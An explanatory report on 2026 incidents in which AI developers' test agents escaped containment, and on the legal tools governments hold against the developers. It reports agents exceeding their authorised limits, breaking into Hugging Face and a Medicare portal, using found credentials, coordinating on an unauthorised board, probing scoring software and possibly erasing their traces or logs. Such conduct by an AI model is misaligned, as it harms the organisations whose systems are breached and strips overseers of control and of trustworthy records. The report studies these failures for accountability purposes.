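# How governments can force AI companies to bring autonomous systems under control

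## What does it mean to force a company to control its AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies that build and run AI systems rather than the customers who use them, set most of the limits on those systems. Governments can impose limits too, but only through laws that some official has the authority to use, and legislators passed most of those laws for other purposes. This mismatch began to matter in 2026. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during testing. The best-known case was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or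 computer code.

The bluntest demand an authority could make of an AI developer is "shut the system down or face prosecution". No public report up to early December 2026 shows police making this demand. The nearest real case is from Philadelphia. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly selected websites, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a fabricated witness tip to the city police department's page for unsolved murders. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (AFP, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) quotes the department as calling the delay "unacceptable" and saying that the company "must strengthen its safeguards". Neither article mentions a threat of charges.

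### Five questions for any demand

The same five questions help with every legal instrument, from a polite letter to a criminal trial:

1. Who makes the demand?
2. Under what legal power?
3. What must the company do?
4. What follows if it refuses?
5. Who can review the demand?

These questions show how little the schematic police threat contains. The officer making it can investigate the company but, in serious cases, usually does not decide whether to charge it. The officer must identify a specific offence, because criminal law forbids particular conduct and gives the police no general authority over a company's products. "Shut down" could mean several acts. If the company refused, it would face an investigation and perhaps, much later, a trial, and the system could keep running in the meantime. Nobody reviews the threat itself, because it is not binding. A judge becomes involved only when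 officials ask for a warrant or prosecutors bring a charge.

On 16 January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, published by his office, cites sections of the state's civil, penal and business codes and lists the acts that had to stop, including helping others to make or spread the images. xAI had five days to confirm what steps it was taking. It was clear who was making the demand, under what law, and what xAI had to do, but no penalty was attached yet. A cease-and-desist letter warns of legal action but is not binding by itself, so the CalMatters headline, *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026), overstates what Bonta had done. To punish a refusal,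 he would have had to go to court, where xAI could have defended itself.

A demand the White House made in October is harder to classify. Anthropic's test agents had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) says that incident prompted the first "action" of the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on AI. The task force's leaders told AI companies to report and correct security incidents, and called the process "not optional", AFP reported. AFP named no statute behind the demand. A week later, the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026). Without a named statute, an outsider cannot tell what penalty a refusal would bring or which court could hear an objection. A company that depends on the government's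 goodwill may well comply anyway, but it would be responding to influence rather than legal compulsion.

### Who can do what

Police can investigate by questioning people and, usually with a judge's warrant, searching offices and seizing computers as evidence. Prosecutors then decide whether the evidence supports a charge. In the United States, a federal felony case normally also needs an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutor's evidence. In England and Wales, the police can charge many minor offences themselves, while the Crown Prosecution Service decides on the serious ones. An officer who says "or face prosecution" is therefore usually predicting a decision that someone else will make.

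Criminal procedure gives the police power over suspects and evidence, but not the power to close a business. Under both American and English law, a lasting closure generally requires a decision by a judge or a licensing body. American cities that want to shut a nuisance property typically sue for a court order. England and Wales have a limited exception. Under the Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014, a senior officer can issue a closure notice for premises linked to public nuisance or disorder, but the notice lapses within 48 hours unless a magistrates' court intervenes. Parliament wrote that power for buildings that cause trouble for their neighbours, so it would be poorly suited to a model that runs in several data centres, some of them possibly abroad.

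Many of the American demands of 2026 came from state attorneys general, who combine these roles. They can investigate a company and sue it in civil court on the public's behalf, and in many states they can also prosecute some crimes. They are therefore well placed to act first when no specialised regulator exists.

Statutes let regulators license an activity, inspect it and order changes. Few regulators deal mainly with AI. Australia's government said in November 2026 that it would create an AI safety regulator able to evaluate models and enforce "significant penalties", as Reuters reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and the regulator cannot issue orders until parliament passes it.

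Courts can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and can punish disobedience as contempt. They act only when someone brings a case.

Ministries hold national-security powers, which they can often use faster and with less explanation. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive, an order restricting the transfer of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes governments' grounds for ordering technology shut down as "muddled and fragmented", and the use of a trade rule to suspend access to AI models supports that description.

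### The ladder of pressure

These powers form a rough ladder, from requests that a company may ignore to proceedings that can end in a conviction.

| Rung | Who usually uses it | What it can compel | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Any official | Nothing | Bad publicity, or a move up the ladder |
| Information demand | Investigators, regulators, legislators | Documents, data or testimony, if a law backs the demand | A court can enforce it |
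| Warning letter | Attorneys general, regulators | Nothing by itself | A lawsuit, an order or a charge may follow |
| Administrative order | Regulators, ministries | The acts that the statute allows, such as suspending a service | Fines, loss of a licence, sometimes charges |
| Injunction | Courts, when someone sues | The acts that the judge specifies | Punishment for contempt |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors, then courts | A defence in court; after conviction or a settlement, fines and conditions | The case goes on without its cooperation |

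Prosecutors sometimes begin by asking for voluntary changes. On 3 December 2026 a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The group wrote to several companies to ask for meetings and proposed five measures, including human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and a crisis protocol that a user cannot override by calling the conversation role play, according to HeadTopics, in *Prosecutors urge AI companies to add safeguards against gun violence*. Its members can charge people in their own jurisdictions, but they do not use that power when they ask for a meeting. Companies can ignore such requests. Japan's economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, had said in January that officials asked Musk's platform X for immediate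 improvements to Grok and received no reply, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *California demands Elon Musk's xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026).

An information demand leaves the system running, but it can reveal what the company knows to people outside it. The usual form is a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. California's investigation of OpenAI suggests what such inquiries can uncover. When the state sued the company on 16 November, it said OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR noted in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state also accused the company of stonewalling, and OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and would continue to. Investigators may not know which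 records to ask for, because the company holds them.

A company that ignores a valid administrative order breaks the law, whatever the merits of the original complaint. It usually has to obey first and argue afterwards, unless a court suspends the order. Ignoring a warning letter is not usually an offence in itself, so the authority still has to prove its complaint. An injunction has the same force as an order, but the authority has to persuade a judge to grant it. In its November suit, California alleged unfair competition and public nuisance, and asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing the conduct.

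Prosecution stands at the top because it is the most severe step, but it may be one of the slowest ways to stop a machine. For most crimes, prosecutors must prove a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that whatever an agent may "intentionally" do would be hard to attribute to its developer. A company cannot go to prison, and a fine alone leaves the model running. Control would have to come from conditions on the company, for instance in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges and drop them if the company keeps its promises.

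Authorities do not have to escalate one step at a time. Bonta announced his investigation of xAI only two days before he sent the letter, and the US government's June directive to Anthropic was binding from the start.

### Restrict, suspend, withdraw or halt

A shutdown order is a binding command from a government or court to stop running, offering or developing a system. These are three different acts, and an authority can also ask for something milder.

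Restricting a feature leaves the system in use and removes or narrows one function. xAI did this under pressure in January, when it limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers. Reuters found in tests the same day that Grok still produced sexualised images privately on request, according to Free Malaysia Today. A restriction is the least disruptive remedy, but someone has to test whether it works.

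Suspending access temporarily cuts off some or all users. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the Grok app, as The Hans India reported in *California orders xAI to halt Grok's non-consensual sexual deepfakes*. A suspension can affect more users than the government intended. According to Mondaq, the June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from American users, so it disabled the two models for everyone.

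Withdrawing a model means the developer stops offering it altogether. This works if customers reach the model through servers the developer controls. It fails for models with open weights, because the developer has published the files for anyone to download and run and cannot recall the copies.

An order to halt development stops a company from training or testing new models, even internally. Florida's attorney general sought an emergency order of this kind against OpenAI in September (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). In November, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to freeze the development of increasingly advanced models at five companies (*Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the groups' press release in the Orlando Advocate).

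The choice among these remedies matters because the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during tests. If a regulator had withdrawn Claude Haiku 4.5 from every customer in June, Anthropic's internal test could still have sent the false tip to Philadelphia in July. An order that covers only what a company sells doesn't restrict its internal tests, while one that halts all development also stops repairs unless it includes an exception.

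### Containment and self-governance

Officials often want better containment rather than a shutdown. Containment means the technical and organisational limits that should keep a system within the actions its developer has authorised. The Philadelphia incident shows how such limits can fail. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in or opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not from sending forms, as the company acknowledged in the report quoted by The Pulse of NH. Written instructions protect only against what their author foresaw, and only if the model follows them. Cutting internet access is cruder but more reliable. Anthropic later did this for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. In remarks quoted in Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide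 Tip to Police*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should also always be able to pause or stop a model in the middle of a task.

No reported order required Anthropic to cut that connection. It was exercising self-governance, in which a company sets, applies and can change its own safety rules. President Trump endorsed this approach on 29 September 2026, when six technology companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The law firm Crowell & Moring stressed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the commitments are voluntary.

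A company that governs itself can act quickly because it doesn't need a judge's permission to switch off its own test, but it also decides when anyone else finds out. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip nine days after Anthropic discovered it and 81 days after the model sent it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that the decision to notify was, as Reuters put it, at their discretion for now.

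## What did AI agents do in 2026, and how did governments find out?

In each of the 2026 incidents, AI agents got past limits that their developers had relied on, or did something that the limits did not cover. Officials usually heard from the developer, weeks or months later, or from outside researchers who had found traces of the agents online. Governments learned of most of the incidents through voluntary reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that reporting a breach was still up to them.

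### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

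OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It said that several models were running with reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model had mainly driven the incident. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

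In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The breach led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their records of past tests, where they found incidents that nobody outside the companies had noticed.

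### The Medicare portal

One of those incidents happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, but most accounts give the US date, 18 June. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

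Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August. Four weeks later, on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next afternoon during a routine check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

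OpenAI and the Australian government were both slow, though OpenAI was much slower. A legal duty to report would have shortened the company's four weeks of silence, but not, by itself, the nine-day delay within the government.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack and the risks of AI agents. The agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal five weeks earlier. OpenAI had not yet searched its records, and it learned of this only in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

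### The American government websites

Outside researchers uncovered much of what is known about the American cases. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searched public records of web traffic for signs of AI agents. Its first report traced such activity back to 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face incident, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. In late May, agents probed the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a public statistics site, apparently without success. In June, they downloaded a public file from the same Australian health institute.

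*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a second report from 30 September (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), described more than 200,000 requests that agents sent to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. One was a crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The requests matched a question in a Google test of online research skills: which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying? The agents had apparently received an ordinary research question and no instruction to hack anything.

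More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI. Transluce also found failed attacks on Library and Archives Canada by agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Agents also probed websites of the White House, several federal departments and five states, using what the lab called aggressive tactics short of hacking.

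On 25 September, Transluce told the Education Department about the attempt. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026) reported that Transluce had already alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by its agents.

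SlashGear's *ChatGPT Goes Rogue* questions how serious these incidents were. The Census data was already public, the SEC knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. SlashGear adds that OpenAI may benefit from alarming stories, because they make its technology look impressive to investors and help its executives argue for a say in regulation.

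The sceptics are right about what the agents obtained from American government websites, where Transluce itself found no case of agents gaining non-public information. But Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* points out that at the Census Bureau the agents used developer credentials they had found online. Using another person's credentials goes beyond looking at a public page. The sceptics' argument also doesn't apply to Medicare, where some of the data was not public, or to Hugging Face, which suffered a real intrusion.

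### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

In August, while collecting transcripts (the saved records of what a model wrote and did) to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its first scan had left out. The set contained a fourth breach, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic reported no further incidents of similar severity.

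It did find less serious ones, including 20 visa applications that Claude had submitted to the State Department, which Anthropic reported to officials on 8 October. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2025, though accounts differ on the year of those 19. The review also found the false murder tip in Philadelphia. The police website's spam filter had caught the tip before any investigator read it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police learned that an AI model had written it only when Anthropic told them.

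Meta and Google made disclosures of their own about models that had got into other organisations' computers during testing, as Tucker recounted.

The organisations on the receiving end waited very different lengths of time for an explanation:

| Incident | When it happened | Who identified it | When the affected organisation heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Transluce | 25 September, after 100 days |
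| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September, after 83 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Noticed it itself; learned the source on 21 July |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October, after 81 days |
| New South Wales government | About the start of October | OpenAI | Within 48 hours |

The New South Wales case suggests that the long delays were avoidable. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI told Australia's parliament that it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. The company credited this monitoring for the quick notice in the New South Wales case. In the older cases, it was searching records of tests that had finished months earlier.

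### What "unexplained" means

Investigators can list many of the websites that agents visited and the data they took. They know less about what an agent was trying to achieve at a given moment, and less still about why its training produced a system that would act this way. The behaviour is unexplained in this sense, which does not imply that the agents were conscious or had turned against governments. Developers use the term "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from what they intended or authorised.

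The aim of the agents at Hugging Face, meaning the goal that best explains what they did and wrote, is the best-understood part of the story. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. They could investigate the agents' aim because the agents had left many messages to each other.

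Their evidence had limits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could not trace how the behaviour had developed over the earlier weeks, when OpenAI missed the warning signs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An investigator who treats a spoofed transcript as accurate could misunderstand why the agents acted as they did.

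On 1 October, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security published an analysis of other incidents, in which agents had targeted Australian government websites and other public bodies between March and September. The agents had tried to erase traces of their activity, but the firm could not determine whether this was deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. For example, they had used temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. An agent might choose such an inbox to hide its work or because it was the quickest way to get an email address, and the trace would look the same in either case.

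These findings are compatible because METR explained what a group of agents was trying to achieve during one week in July, while Asymmetric Security asked whether particular acts at other times were attempts at concealment. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models sometimes tried, unsuccessfully, to erase or change their own activity logs during internal tests. This makes deliberate concealment more plausible but does not prove it in the Australian cases.

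Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. He told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed systems following their instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). This is partly true of the Medicare case, where the agent was doing the research it had been told to do. But nobody had told it to enter a closed part of a government portal, and an instruction to find a figure does not explain why a model would choose that method.

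Authorities can establish that an agent entered a system even if they don't know why it did, but they need to know the cause to judge whether a fix will work. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that independent investigators should examine whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the root cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

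### The state subpoenas

American states acted before the federal government, at least in public. On 3 August, Alabama and 14 other states sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve its records and to stop its most advanced hacking tests until it could show it controlled them responsibly. The company was free to decline. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then opened a consumer-protection investigation and issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026).

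California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena at the start of October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California law lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, he can ask a judge to order it to comply, and the judge can punish continued refusal as contempt. The company can argue that the demand is too broad or covers privileged material, such as advice from its lawyers.

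Bonta said he wanted to determine whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible for cyberattacks by its models, including attacks during testing. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* stresses that the subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation. The state sued about six weeks later. By then the investigation had led OpenAI to admit how often it lost control of its agents, but the state also accused the company of stonewalling, which suggests that investigators did not get everything they wanted.

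### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR is one of the few outside groups to have worked with both companies' internal records, which may be why the agency included it. According to Infobae, Reuters described the investigation as the first official US enforcement action over out-of-control agents, although Alabama had issued its subpoena five weeks before the investigation became public.

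On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena, as Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported. In the demands, each more than 50 pages long, the agency asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

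The request for marketing materials follows from the law the FTC enforces, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company had told customers that its models could not leave their test environments while its logs showed that they had, the agency could argue that the company had deceived them. The law fits the break-ins themselves poorly, because Hugging Face and Services Australia were not consumers misled by an advertisement.

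A civil investigative demand from the FTC can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company may ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC cannot fine it directly and has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. As of 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae. By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

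### The legislators' inquiries

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. A senator acting alone cannot make a company answer questions. If a Senate committee issues a subpoena, the company must respond, and the Senate can go to court to enforce the subpoena or refer a refusal to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Even then, a committee can only gather facts and propose laws, and it cannot order a developer to change or switch off a model.

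A joint committee of Australia's parliament was already studying AI when the Medicare breach became known, and it called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, and either house can fine or imprison a person for contempt. These powers are hard to enforce against someone who lives in California. The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend the hearing on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

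Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting the organisations involved. He accepted that it should have reported partial information sooner. He agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

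Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, later tabled dated emails and text messages about the Medicare breach from the government's files, after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. They show delays by both OpenAI and the government. The government set up a task force and began reviewing its computer systems. At the time of the hearing, it was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

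### Who holds the evidence

Developers hold most of the evidence about these incidents. OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data, which cost more than US$500,000 a day, and that it needed its own AI models to help. An attorney general's office could not read that much material even if the company delivered all of it. Investigators instead ask for the records of particular incidents and rely on the company to have found them.

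A company can miss things even when it searches in earnest, as Anthropic did with its fourth breach. It may also have reasons to search less thoroughly. Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen its investigation. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that this denial was narrow. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records that OpenAI controls.

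Independent researchers offer a partial check. Fortune (2026) reported that in early September a group called the Nightingale collective found agents posting messages on an obscure German wiki, and that within a week researchers had found other websites the agents had used. The wiki activity dated from May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web has called relying on outsiders with public data to detect agents fragile, and asked when OpenAI itself learned of the May incident. Such researchers can find only agents that leave public traces. They usually cannot see the agents' reasoning, which is why Transluce could not say what some of the requests to the Education Department were for.

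Their findings are still useful to an official with a subpoena. An investigator who has Transluce's report can demand every record of what OpenAI's agents were doing on the Education Department's site on 17 June, rather than asking in general terms whether they had misbehaved on government websites. The company would then find it much harder to overlook the incident or leave it out of its answer.

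The British government can also learn what agents do by running its own tests. The AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs with agents powered by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Jungco 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*). Because the test runs were its own, the institute could examine them without a subpoena or a company's disclosure. But its containment also failed, and it said some agents had directed "potentially harmful activity" at real people and organisations, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. The institute can observe only its own tests, so it could not have observed the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, which both began inside OpenAI.

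## Can police or prosecutors threaten an AI company with criminal charges?

Police and prosecutors can warn an AI company that it may face charges, but the warning has little effect unless the company could plausibly be guilty of a crime. A prosecutor may be able to use logs to prove that an agent broke into a computer, but must also connect the break-in to the developer and, for nearly every serious offence, prove what people at the company intended or knew. The agent cannot be tried, because the law does not treat software as a person, and no general rule makes a developer guilty of whatever its software does.

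After the attack on Hugging Face, some lawyers found this absurd. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession included, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* likewise claims that OpenAI's announcement contained every element of a hacking offence. But replacing the agent with an employee introduces human intent. An employee who hacks a computer usually means to do it, and American law can treat that intention as the employer's. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly exploited such a weakness would commit a crime, but that the question is more complex when an agent does it.

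Criminal law distinguishes several degrees of fault. People act intentionally when they mean to do something or cause a result. They act knowingly when they are aware of a fact or practically certain of a result. They act recklessly when they see a serious risk and take it without good reason. They act negligently when they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, though the failure usually has to be gross to count as a crime. A strict-liability offence has at least one part for which the prosecution doesn't have to prove any of these degrees of fault.

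### What the hacking laws require

Federal prosecutors in the United States would probably look first at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Its broadest offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Another offence punishes recklessly damaging a computer, but only if the defendant broke into it intentionally. Recklessness about the break-in itself is not enough for either offence.

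Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the company would argue that nobody there intended the access. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), from the law firm Ballard Spahr, treated the company's liability as an open question in August.

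In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why OpenAI had not been charged and how its case differed from the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released that program in 1988, and it spread much faster than he had planned. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the government had to prove he meant to enter the computers but not that he meant to damage them. Morris plainly intended to enter other people's computers, since he wrote the worm to do so, whereas OpenAI had set up a test that its agents were supposed to stay inside. A commenter on Schneier's post thought the OpenAI case looked more like recklessness, which is a fair description.

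Against this, Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents were capable of it. After several incidents, Kajunju said, a repeat is at least "knowing". A history of incidents is good evidence of recklessness but weaker evidence of intention. A construction company digging a long tunnel may know from experience that workers get hurt on such projects, but we don't usually say that it intends the injuries. Kajunju's argument gets stronger as incidents accumulate. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If a company runs thousands of agents with a record like that, a prosecutor could argue that another break-in was practically certain, even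 if nobody could say when. No court has yet accepted that argument against an AI developer.

There is also a dispute about who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does the work. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court held that when an agent from the AI company Perplexity shopped on Amazon for a customer, the customer had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). According to a legal analysis summarised by Ropes & Gray (2026), the result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the website.

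The Perplexity ruling came in a civil case about an agent doing what its users had asked, so it protects developers less than it may seem to. In an internal test, the developer sets the task rather than a customer, and the agent usually runs on computers the developer controls. A court could follow the ruling's reasoning and still find that the developer "accessed" the victim's computer. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the developer intended the access.

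British law has a similar gap. Sections 1, 3 and 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 all require the defendant to know that the access or act is unauthorised. Section 1 covers making a computer perform a function with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, though the defendant does not need to have a particular computer in mind. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that might impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. It also covers causing an act to be done, so it fits a developer better than section 1 does. Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, including disruption of health services, and requires intention or recklessness about the damage.

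Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data (data behind an access control such as a password). The defendant must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. It is a more serious offence to cause a change to data while knowing that the change is unauthorised and being at least reckless about whether it will impair the data or access to it. Under the Code, a person "causes" access or a change by substantially contributing to it, which could include running the agent that did it.

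The distinction between access and modification may matter in the Medicare breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had read non-public files and written files to an internal server, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Under the Code, adding data counts as modifying it. Prosecutors would still need to show that someone at OpenAI knew the change was unauthorised and recognised a risk of impairment. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said a government task force would consider what it means legally to gain unauthorised access "in an unintended way".

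### How a company acquires a state of mind

American federal law makes it fairly easy to attribute an employee's state of mind to a company. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee, even a junior one, commits while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an engineer deliberately let an agent enter a stranger's computer to get a better test result, OpenAI or Anthropic could be guilty even if no executive knew.

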